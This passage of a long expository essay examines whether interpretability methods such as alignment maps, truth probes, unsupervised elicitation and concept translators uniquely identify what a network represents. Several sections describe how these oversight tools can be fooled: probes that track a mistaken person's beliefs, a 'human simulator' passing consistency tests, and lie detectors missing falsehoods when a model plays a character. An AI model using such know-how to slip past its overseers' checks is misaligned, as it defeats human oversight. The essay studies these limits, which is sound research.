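They started with the matching task above, where each item is a list of four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 units and solved the task more than 99% of the time. The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests the variables are hard to locate there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers. So a researcher using only linear maps would conclude that the layers differ in how they store the variables, while one using non-linear maps would see no difference.

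They then tried a network whose weights were still random, so it implemented no algorithm for the task. The most complex map reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy in the first layer, in the best of five attempts. The theorem does not cover this case, because the network cannot solve the task. But this accuracy is measured only on runs with a swap, where the alignment map can determine what the rest of the network receives.

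One algorithm did not fit. It stores a copy of the first item, rather than whether the first two items match, and does all the comparing at the end. Accuracy stayed at about 50%, roughly chance, for all three kinds of map. This is not evidence that the network lacks the information, because Sutter and colleagues found that different inputs led to different activations in this network. They think their non-linear maps were too small to extract the first item. A larger map might have succeeded, so the failure shows only that training did not find a suitable map.

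A second task shows that two algorithms can both fit the same network. The network has to decide whether items 1 and 2 match and items 3 and 4 match, or items 3 and 4 match and items 5 and 6 match. One algorithm evaluates each of these two conditions and checks whether either is true. The other checks whether items 3 and 4 match, and whether at least one of the other pairs does. The two always give the same answer, but they store different variables. Linear maps favoured the algorithm that checks items 3 and 4 separately, particularly in later layers. With the most flexible maps, both algorithms reached nearly perfect accuracy.

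Language models gave the most striking result. In the indirect object identification task, a model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Of the models they used, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task.

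With non-linear maps, accuracy was perfect at all four sizes when the weights were random. The two small models can't do the task even after training, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them, though less well than before training. For the 410-million-parameter model, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps rose with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only once training was complete. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to take this as support for linear maps but can't justify that formally.

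Training does not always find a map. Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on five versions of the 410-million-parameter model, each trained from different random weights. One version never learned the task. Another did, but the non-linear map failed to align with it, which they attribute to poor training of the map.

In the main experiments, the maps were trained and tested on different sentences that could contain the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for testing, no map worked for the random network, but for the trained network the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. So the map for the random network had probably learned something about particular names rather than who gives something to whom. But the theorem still implies that if we include the new names among the inputs, some other alignment map handles them too.

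### How this compares with Newman's argument

Sutter and colleagues' result is stronger than Newman's in one respect. Newman needed only a relation with the right pattern among the objects as they are, whereas an alignment map must also match what the network would do if we changed its activations. Putnam's rock does not meet this requirement. Chalmers demanded something close to it, but he also wanted the physical parts to be distinct, and an alignment map can mix all the units in a layer. If we can divide the layer however we like, testing what would happen under changes does not rule out unwanted algorithms.

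In the proof above, we choose a different activation pattern for each possible swap. Ruyant relied on a similar freedom in his reply to Ladyman, where he chose a different set of objects for each possible world.

The theorem resembles Ketland's even more closely than Newman's. Sutter and colleagues fix the alignment map at both ends, so the network's inputs and answers keep their ordinary meanings, as observational terms do in a Ramsey sentence. The algorithm's inner variables are like theoretical terms, since they may correspond to anything. If the network's observable behaviour is right and the network is large enough, every algorithm with the same behaviour fits. Two people who disagree about whether the network compares two pairs or copies the first item are then like two people who agree about which notes sound higher but disagree about whether the causes vibrate faster or are heavier.

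In other respects the theorem is weaker than Newman's. He needed only the right number of objects, but Sutter and colleagues need all five assumptions. "Any algorithm" means any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network, so the theorem doesn't imply that a chess program also translates French. It also covers only swaps of values that arise from some input or from an earlier swap, and not a stricter test that could set activations to arbitrary values. Newman's relation on four objects is a short list that anybody can write down, but an alignment map for a language model would have to list patterns for infinitely many texts. The theorem gives no reason to expect that we could find such a map from a limited number of examples. The map that failed on new names is an example of this problem.

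### Several algorithms in one small network

Ambiguity can also arise without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the field's standard tests identify a single explanation of what a network does. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could check every group of units instead of training a map.

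They tested two algorithms:

- Compute "A or B" and "not both A and B", and return 1 if both are true.
- Compute "A and not B" and "B and not A", and return 1 if either is true.

The two algorithms always give the same answer, but their inner variables record different things. In the first algorithm, "A or B" is false when the inputs are 0 and 0 and true when they are 1 and 1. Both variables of the second algorithm are false in both cases, so they don't distinguish these cases. The second algorithm's "A and not B" distinguishes the inputs 1 and 0 from the inputs 0 and 1, which neither variable of the first algorithm does.

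Méloux and colleagues found 159 ways to match the two algorithms to the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and each algorithm matched in more than one place. They also tried the opposite approach, which starts by looking for a part of the network that does the whole job alone, and found 85 such parts.

These matches show that a uniqueness claim is false, but they do not show that an existence claim is trivial, because groups of whole units are a limited class and some algorithms might have had no match. Even if the network contains both pairs of variables and both descriptions are correct, perfect accuracy does not settle which variables the network uses to reach its answer, and researchers usually want to know this. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether we need a single explanation, since an explanation that lets us predict and control the network may be enough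 for some purposes. Their network is also far smaller than any language model, so the number of matches may not carry over.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a network and an algorithm can agree under all corresponding interventions without this showing where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. Finding them takes an additional alignment, which divides the network's variables into groups and assigns a group to each variable of the algorithm.

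### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter and colleagues (2025) wrote that their problem does not arise if we allow only linear maps. The proof above does need a non-linear map, since no rotation could send every activation pattern to a row of identical numbers. But a follow-up, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), shows that linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use.

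Their leading example is a deliberately absurd algorithm that uses singular verbs for men and plural verbs for women. English verbs agree with the subject in number but not in gender ("the man is", "the woman is"). No competent language model follows this algorithm, but a linear map can make it look as though one does.

Suppose that two quantities in a layer matter here. Let *g* be −1 if the subject is a man and +1 if it is a woman, and let the model use a plural verb exactly when *n* is positive. In every sentence about one person, *n* is −1. The model never uses *g* to choose the verb. Now re-describe each pair (*g*, *n*) as (*g* + *n*/2, *g*), which is linear and reversible:

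- A sentence about a man has *g* = −1 and *n* = −1, which becomes (−1.5, −1).
- A sentence about a woman has *g* = +1 and *n* = −1, which becomes (0.5, 1).

If we replace the first quantity in the man's sentence with the one from the woman's, we get (0.5, −1). Reversing the map gives *g* = −1 and *n* = 3, so the model now uses a plural verb. The quantity *g* + *n*/2 only combines a difference that the model records with a quantity that affects its output, but this result makes it look like a variable that gender sets and that controls the verb.

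*Parasite Features* gives this name to such variables and proves that a reversible linear map can produce one whenever three conditions hold. Some direction in the layer must separate the two groups of inputs, some direction must control the output, and the groups must be compact and far enough apart compared with how far the map has to push the activations. The paper also proves a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions.

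They tested the gender example on a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The maps gave strong control over the verb in several layers. A high score can therefore be misleading, since we know from English grammar that the variable is spurious. This example does no harm on its own, though, because nobody would have seriously proposed that algorithm.

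Their other example is more worrying because researchers had proposed the variable. When we add 27 and 64, we carry a one to the tens column. If a model stores "carry a one" as a variable, we should be able to take its value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, put it into 27 + 64, and get 81 instead of 91. Searches using rotations had failed to find such a variable in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, which answers over 99% of these sums correctly. Searches using the slightly more flexible maps found one that worked well.

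The researchers then deleted the two directions the map had picked out, and the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random directions left it at about 99.1%. So the variable can control the answer, but the model adds almost as well without it. The researchers also found that the same separation between sums with and without a carry could shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which suggests that the link between carrying and the tens digit came from the map, not the model.

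This evidence is good but not conclusive. As the same researchers acknowledge, language models can sometimes compensate when we delete a part they normally use. Their definition of a parasite feature also requires the two directions to be "causally independent", and they give sufficient conditions for this but no exact definition. We can use our knowledge of English to decide that the gender and verb directions are unrelated, but we can't decide the same for carrying and the tens digit, because carrying is supposed to affect the tens digit. The open question is whether it does so in this model through these two directions.

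## Concept translators that must preserve given relations

If we fix the relations on both sides before looking for a match, as with the acquaintances and colleagues in two towns, the search can fail. People have tried to translate between ontologies using at least three kinds of given relation: logical relations between statements, the way one state follows another, and degrees of similarity. With each kind, there may be no match, several matches, or a single match that is wrong because it assigns internal states to concepts they don't stand for.

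### A statement and its negation

A statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this rule to look for a language model's own view of what is true. They wanted to avoid human labels because a model trained on them may copy people's mistakes. They thought that truth obeys consistency rules which "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy", so that the rules might be enough to find it. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

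1. Write each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the word itself no longer separates the two groups.
4. Train a probe, which here is a weighted sum of the activations squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. We read the result as the probability that the text is true.

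Write p⁺ for the probe's output on the "Yes" text and p⁻ for its output on the "No" text. Training minimises the average over all questions of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 would make it zero without favouring either answer, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 for both texts gives 1.45.

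On ten datasets, the probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models. Asking the models directly, and correcting for any preference for one answer, gave 67.2%, while probes trained on the correct answers gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the test questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the probe's accuracy.

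The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". If a probe satisfies the rule, so does the same probe with its answers reversed, because exchanging truth and falsity is an automorphism of the negation relation. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher score. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the "true" end without labels, because "A and B" is true only when both parts are, and exchanging true and false turns this rule into the rule for "or".

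The larger problem is that swapping the values for any single question also satisfies the rule. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions achieves the lowest possible loss. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. The two outputs always add up to one and are never uncertain, so the loss is zero.

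With four questions there are eight texts, and 256 ways to label the eight as true or false. The rule excludes 240 of these, so it is not empty in the way Newman's existence claim is. But the remaining 16 include one for every possible set of answers to the four questions, so the rule can't determine which answers are right.

The theorem does not guarantee that a weighted sum of activations can compute every feature, or that training would find that sum. Farquhar and colleagues therefore planted distracting features and checked what the probes learned. In one test, they asked the language model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many probes separated the two words perfectly. In another, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes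 predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In a third, Alice never gave her opinion on the question, but earlier examples showed that she always answers wrongly about companies. Almost half the probes then matched her wrong answers about companies and gave correct answers about everything else.

The results with Alice are a little ambiguous. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may have tracked only whether the word in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. But they also give a reason to expect the problem to persist with better methods. Features that represent people's beliefs help a model predict text written by many people, and a person's beliefs can be consistent too. Adding more laws of logic as constraints would exclude "Banana" but not the beliefs of a consistent person who is mistaken. The human simulator that worried Christiano and colleagues, which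 reports what someone watching the video would believe about the diamond, could pass every consistency test.

Consistency may have contributed little to the probes' results. Farquhar and colleagues compared the probes with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and the two methods agreed more often than their accuracies would predict. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the original method's assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left once we remove the difference between "Yes" and "No".

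### Unsupervised elicitation in 2025 and 2026

Later methods rely on the model's existing grasp of concepts much more openly. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a whole set of labels at once instead of a direction in the activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization, gives each set of labels the score

U = α·P − I

P measures how well the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. I counts contradictions, such as calling two different answers to one sum correct, and α sets the balance between P and I. The search starts from a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or changes one label at a time, repairing contradictions as it goes.

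Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. The first two are that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other two make the same comparisons between hacking a program's tests and writing correct code. Of the 16 ways to label the claims true or false, four are free of contradictions. The labelling on which honesty and correct code are the harmless options scores highest. Reversing all four labels is equally consistent, but the result fits the concept "harmful". It scores lower because the claims contain the word "harmless", and the model has learned from human writing how people use that word.

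The table gives the percentage of test items that each method labelled correctly. The tasks were to judge solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), to judge answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca). The labels in the third column are the correct answers for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and the judgements of one person per item for Alpaca.

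| Task | Internal coherence maximization | Training on labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |

The method also did well on a task that people do badly. It identified which of two blog posts a man had written about 80% of the time, matching the accuracy of training on the correct answers, while human judges managed 60%. Wen and colleagues then used it to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained on high-quality human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

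These results do not show that logical structure picks out the right concept. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty for contradictions, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. On Alpaca the penalty was needed, but mainly to exclude an empty solution, because without it the search nearly always gave every item the same label. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested simpler methods. One of them, in which the model labels examples repeatedly using its previous labels as a guide, produced labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

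*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains such methods as a search for the answers that are jointly most likely under the pretrained model, which is the same as preferring the answers that the model can describe most briefly. The bias beyond structure is therefore everything the model learned in pretraining about which distinctions people make. Wen and colleagues tested a case where that knowledge doesn't help. They decided that a poem is better if it mentions the sun, and asked the method which poem in each pair was better. It did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects a poem's quality with the sun, even though labels based on the sun would have been perfectly consistent.

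A concept can also be familiar to the model but less prominent than another. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on data with this problem in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. The methods included contrast-consistent search and the repeated labelling just described, but not internal coherence maximization itself. When the researchers added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the performance of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, which fits the idea that the methods follow whatever stands out most to the model.

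They also used statements by politicians and others from a fact-checking website, each labeled for factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, the predictions of nearly every method agreed more with the labels for leaning, so clear instructions were not enough to select the concept.

Canavan and colleagues also asked the methods to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on examples of which 99% or 100% were safe. Almost none reached a score of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exception reached 0.87 with the larger of two models, after learning from labelled examples of a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. On a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions, which have no agreed answer, as about the sums. Canavan and colleagues warn that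 such failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where nobody can check the answers.

Work on lie detectors supports the same conclusion. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) finds that many probes for truth miss false statements when the model is playing a character who denies the facts. It tests three things that probes may pick up instead of truth: how likely a statement is, what the character believes, and whether the model is complying with its instructions.

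If any function of the questions can count as a feature, some feature always satisfies the negation constraint, and many others do too. More elaborate searches have found the correct concept on several benchmarks, but we know this only because the benchmarks come with answers. The searches succeeded mostly because the pretrained model already favored the concept we meant, and they fail when another concept is more prominent.

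### What follows what

In a second approach, the given relations link each state to the states that follow it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to its own model of the world. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the goal may no longer make sense. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. In quantum physics, atoms are not clearly defined objects, so the agent needs a way to translate its goal into the new model.

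De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one, and a second map back. Either map may assign probabilities to several states instead of choosing one. For each action, translating a state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The same should hold with the models exchanged, and the sensor readings should agree too. He measures the disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as a translated prediction gives less probability to what the other model predicts. Each new state then gets the value of the old state, or mixture of old states, to which φ sends it.

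In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best map that de Blanc's program found was:

| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
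| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

Under this map the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as we would expect. If its goal had been to stand at place 2, the map would give place 2 its full value and place 3 about half.

The claim that the match is exact can be false, and here it must be, because the corridors have different numbers of places. An agent that steps right from place 3 of the new corridor should arrive at place 4. But if we translate place 3 into the old model, step right there and translate back, de Blanc's figures give probabilities of about 14% for place 3, 36% for place 4 and 50% for place 5.

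A corridor looks the same from either end, a symmetry that de Blanc does not discuss. A map that reverses the corridor, sending the right end of the new one to the left end of the old one, preserves which places are neighbours just as well as a map that does not. The reversing map is excluded because "left" and "right" mean the same actions in both models, and "I am at the right end" is the same reading in both. De Blanc takes the actions and readings to be fixed features of the agent's body, and they play the part of the observational terms in a Ramsey sentence.

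If we knew only that there are two actions and three readings, without knowing which corresponds to which, the reversed map would score exactly as well as the intended one. The agent would have as much reason to go to the left end as to the right. Labeling either the actions or the readings is enough to prevent this. Labeled readings distinguish the ends directly, and labeled actions distinguish them because anyone who keeps stepping right ends up at the right end.

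Labels do not always leave only one possible translation, though. Suppose the corridor is a closed ring of four places that look alike, and the agent can step clockwise or anticlockwise. Labelling the two directions excludes the four automorphisms that flip the ring, but the four rotations remain, so a goal of standing at one particular place could be translated as standing at any of the four.

De Blanc's example is not a hard test of the method, because the sensor reading at the right end would be enough to transfer the goal without comparing dynamics. He reports the best of ten runs from random starting points, and the runs ended in several different solutions. Some map always scores at least nearly as well as any other, so what matters is how good the score is. He does not show that the best map is unique, and he judges it correct because it agrees with intuition. He calls the method ad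 hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

He also leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, as they usually do when we translate from an AI system to a person. A language model that takes in and produces only text has no eyes or hands, so the labels that excluded the mirror image are missing.

### What resembles what

Similarity can be compared between systems that share no actions or senses. People judge orange to be closer to red than to blue, and we can test whether a network's activations for the three words lie at corresponding distances. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues of the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They compared the models' activations for colour words with CIELAB, a system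 that gives each colour three coordinates based on how people see it. They found modest but statistically significant agreement, although the models had learned only from text.

Abdou and colleagues knew which activations belonged to "violet" and which to "olive", so they could test whether this pairing preserves similarity, but not whether the pairing could be recovered from similarity alone. In an unpaired test, we would remove the names and look for the one-to-one map that makes the two sets of distances agree best. This is the matching claim with distances instead of acquaintances, and symmetry can make it fail.

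Twelve hues spaced evenly around a circle can be paired with twelve unlabelled points in 479,001,600 ways. If the points are spaced the same way, 24 of these pairings preserve every distance, but only one is correct. Another of the 24 swaps each hue with its opposite, much like Russell's person who sees red wherever others see green.

Real colours are less regular. Strong yellows are lighter than strong blues, for instance, and irregularities like this could make the best match unique. But the measurements have to be accurate enough to detect them. Suppose that for people the distance from red to orange is 4, from orange to yellow 5, and from red to yellow 8. A model has three points a, b and c, which stand for red, orange and yellow, with distances of 4.6 from a to b, 4.4 from b to c, and 8 from a to c. The correct pairing is off by 0.6 on two distances, a total of 1.2. If we exchange red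 and yellow, the pairing is off by 0.4 on two distances, a total of 0.8. The best match is therefore unique, but it identifies only orange correctly. Errors of this kind are a serious possibility where the agreement is only modest, as in the study of colour words.

The same ambiguity appears in other relations that researchers have found in language models. Williams describes work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who used known dates to train probes to read dates from activations, and found that events lie in order along certain directions. Without any known dates, we could not tell from the distances between events which end of the line is the past. In a well-known older example, subtracting the activations for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly those for "queen". The relation still holds if we swap every male word with its female counterpart.

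An unpaired search also needs a stricter standard of success than a paired test. For a known pairing, we can test whether it fits better than random pairings. A search over ten colours picks the best of 3,628,800 pairings, which will look good even if the two spaces are unrelated. We should therefore compare it with the best match the same search finds between unrelated spaces.

Such a search would also rely on more than structure. We have to choose a layer of the network, a prompt and a measure of distance. When there are many items, we also have to choose a starting point, because we can't try every pairing. Finally, we have to choose the items. If both sets contain the same ten colours, we have already built in the fact that every point on one side has a partner on the other, and we could only assemble the sets by knowing what the activations stood for.

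Even a correct pairing of words with colours would not settle what the activations represent. Williams points out that a match with one structure can be a by-product of a match with another. People use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so the activations may match the colours only because they match how we write about them.

The colour studies therefore show that an approximate match exists between relations that the researchers did not invent for the purpose. This result is informative because it could have turned out false. The studies do not show that the match is unique, and the researchers took the pairing from the colour names rather than discovering it from similarity.

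## What gives a concept translator content

In the studies of colour words, the researchers already knew which activations belonged to which word. These known pairs are anchors, meaning cases where we know the correct translation independently of structure. People have suggested three other things that could make a structural match informative. We can limit which maps may serve as translators, require that the system use the match, or require that the match predict new cases.

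### Anchors

Suppose a guard patrols a ring of eight rooms, walking in either direction, and an AI system has eight internal states, one for each room. We know which rooms adjoin and which states can directly follow one another, but not which state goes with which room. There are 8! = 40,320 one-to-one maps from the states to the rooms. Of these, 16 preserve this structure, because we can rotate the ring to eight positions and flip it in each.

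Suppose we see the guard in the library while the system is in one particular state. This anchor leaves 2 maps. Both match that state to the library, but they order the other states round the ring in opposite directions. A second anchor, for another room, leaves 1 map unless that room is directly opposite the library. Both maps match the same state to the opposite room, so seeing the guard there doesn't rule out either map.

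Two anchors are enough only because we also have the ring. Without it, they would leave 720 maps, and we would need seven anchors to reach a single map. Choosing one map out of 40,320 takes about 15.3 bits of information, of which the ring supplies 11.3, the library 3 and the other room 1. If the guard only walks clockwise and we know which state comes next, just 8 maps preserve the structure, and one anchor is enough to pick out a single map.

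An anchor is useful only if its label is right. Suppose someone records "library" when the guard was in the room next to it. Both structure-preserving maps that fit this record get all eight rooms wrong. A correct anchor for any other state would expose the mistake, because no structure-preserving map fits both. But if people always record the next room clockwise, their anchors agree with one another and with the ring, and the translation is still wrong everywhere. People who watch a doctored video may well make consistent mistakes like this.

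Anchors can also fail to constrain some states. Suppose there is another ring of eight rooms upstairs, adding eight states, and the guard never changes floors during a patrol. Two well-chosen anchors downstairs still leave 16 possible maps for the upper floor. If a staircase joins one room on each floor, and we know which two states correspond to using it, only 2 maps are left. So labels on some cases constrain the translation of others only if given relations connect them.

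### Labels on the cases we can check

The vault example has four possible situations: nothing happens, a thief takes the diamond, a thief takes it and tampers with the camera, or the camera breaks down. If people can label only the first two, where the picture is accurate, then 4 of the 16 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the four situations agree with the labels. The labels rule out the coin flips, because the coin came up heads both times and the diamond is in the vault in only one of the two labeled situations. But one of the remaining 4 records whether the diamond is in the vault, and another records whether the camera shows it there.

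Adding structure does not always exclude the camera's answers. For example, suppose we require that there be some condition X such that the diamond and the picture disagree exactly when X holds. This excludes none of the 4, because for each one we can let X hold exactly where it disagrees with the picture.

The requirement is a Ramsey sentence with X as its variable, and the labelled situations correspond to observable objects. By Ketland's theorem, a Ramsey sentence adds to empirical adequacy only a condition on how many unobservable objects there are. Similarly, if we may choose which relations a translator has to preserve, and the system has different activations wherever the answers differ, then structure and labels together guarantee only that the translator agrees with the labels, and nothing about unlabelled situations.

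Suppose instead that X means "the camera is faulty", and that we can already read this from the activations. In these four situations, the diamond and the picture disagree exactly when the camera is faulty, so only the correct set of answers fits. "Faulty" acts like a mixed predicate kept in the Ramsey sentence, because its meaning is already fixed for both the labelled and the unlabelled situations. "Adjoins" has the same role in the ring of rooms. If we could choose the relation among the states to suit each map, two anchors would leave all 720 maps.

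Keeping X fixed moves the difficulty to another concept, because someone has to find a correct translator for "the camera is faulty". That may be easier, since people can inspect cameras. But if they learn to recognise faults only from crude examples, the translator for "faulty" may not cover a clever thief's tampering.

### Translators that are linear or short to describe

Sutter and colleagues' theorem about alignment maps depends on allowing any map, which suggests restricting the maps we allow. One way to do this is to count the bits needed to describe a translator. A list of 1,000 yes-or-no labels takes 1,000 bits, so if a translator needs as many bits to reproduce those labels, we have found nothing beyond the list.

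We can describe fewer than 2¹⁰¹ translators in 100 bits or less, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels. If the labels came from coin flips, the chance that any of these translators would match them all is less than 1 in 2⁸⁹⁹, or roughly 1 in 10²⁷⁰. So if we find one that does, the activations almost certainly contain something related to the labels.

However, the length of a description depends on the language. In a programming language with a one-letter command that prints our 1,000 labels, the list would count as short. To exclude this, we have to fix the language before we see the labels, and prefer one whose basic words stand for reasonable things. This is close to Lewis's preference for natural properties.

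Researchers more often limit translators to linear ones. Suppose a layer has 4,000 units and we look for a weighted sum of their activations that matches the labels of 1,000 inputs. This gives 1,000 equations in 4,000 unknown weights. A solution exists for every set of labels, including random ones, as long as no activation pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Linearity may therefore exclude nothing when there are 1,000 labels, though it excludes nearly every set of a million labels.

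The main objection to limiting the class is that doing so assumes something about how the system encodes concepts. If the system stores a concept in a form outside the class, we will wrongly conclude that the concept is missing. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks (which read a sequence one item at a time) that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, the direction of a pattern of activations records which symbol occurred and the pattern's size records the symbol's position, so no linear map separates the two.

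There is also a case for linear maps. If we can read a variable from a layer with a weighted sum, the next part of the network probably can too, since networks compute weighted sums at every step. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly. But most researchers look for linear variables, so the lack of counterexamples is weaker evidence than it seems. In neuroscience, where researchers fit linear maps between computational models and brain recordings, some think these maps are too permissive and others think they are too restrictive.

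Methods that don't mention linearity also rest on assumptions, which *Position* (2026) urges interpretability researchers to state. It notes that researchers who train probes assume a small part of the activations holds the relevant information. Those who swap activations between runs assume the swap doesn't trigger a normally dormant process.

A restricted class can also admit wrong translators, such as the linear map that seemed to make a subject's gender control the verb. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that its measure of how well a simple model summarises a complex one does not by itself exclude gerrymandered maps "made complex enough to pass". The paper lists three partial remedies: giving each variable of the simple model its own separate group of parts, penalising maps that ignore a real causal influence, and changing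 several variables at once.

### Correspondences that the system uses

Someone could find a short, linear translator for something that makes no difference to what the system does. Philosophers who think minds represent the world by sharing its structure have had to deal with this possibility. Williams explains that few of them think a structural match is enough, since such matches are everywhere. They usually add that the system must exploit the match, so that the match helps explain why the system succeeds.

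The standard example is a rat finding its way. Certain cells in its brain are each most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected to each other. According to several models of route planning, the brain uses these connections to work out the shortest way to a goal. If so, the rat reaches the goal because the connections match the layout of its surroundings, and it would do worse if they matched less well.

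Williams, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, divides exploitation into two conditions. One is causal sensitivity, which means the system's processing responds to the internal relation. In Shea's example, neurons differ slightly in colour, and the differences might happen to match some pattern in the person's environment. The match represents nothing because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons.

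The other condition, success relevance, is that the system succeeds because its internal relation matches this particular structure in the world. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. The frog's brain may well respond to the distances between its own activity patterns, but their match with the asteroids doesn't explain how the frog catches flies.

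### Two rival explanations

When a language model's activations match something in the world, the model may represent that thing, but Williams gives two other possible explanations. The match may be a coincidence, which is plausible when so many matches are possible. Or it may be a side effect, as it could be for the colour words, if the model relies only on the statistics of how people use words.

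Williams proposes changing the activations to separate real representation from the side effect. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is". People may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust the activations for countries and cities to match the real capitals more closely, and separately to match the word statistics more closely. The model is exploiting whichever match improves its performance more.

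We then have to decide what counts as good performance. For animals, Shea looks at what made a behaviour persist, whether evolution, the animal's own survival or learning. Frogs snap at small black flying things, but they have kept the habit because those things were usually flies, so a frog that swallows something else has failed. Williams applies the same idea to training language models. Pretraining adjusts a model according to which word came next in a text, while later training on human ratings favours answers because of what they mean, including whether they are true. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed, a model with only pretraining would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", but a model trained to give true answers would fail by giving the same answer.

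Williams discusses two studies that come close to what he wants. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that language models add a pattern to their activations when they name a country's capital. Adding the pattern from a question about Poland to the activations for China moved the model towards "Beijing". This suggests that the model's processing responds to a relation between patterns, although the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from activations, then pushed the activations away from the correct coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the country the city is in.

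Williams points out that Chen and colleagues scored their models against the truth, although the models had only learned to predict words. They also didn't test whether a match with word statistics would explain the result equally well. Williams's argument therefore shows that a language model could exploit a match with the world, but not that any does.

However, the side effect may not be entirely a rival. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that the way people use words to deal with the world shapes word statistics, so a model can inherit a limited kind of reference from them. Rhee also reports the view of Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that relations among words are not enough for this, and that a model's internal states must also carry information about the world and have a history of selection that gives them that function. Even if Rhee is right, someone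 who needs a translator has to know whether it tracks the world or what people write about it, because the two differ wherever people are mistaken.

### Control without use

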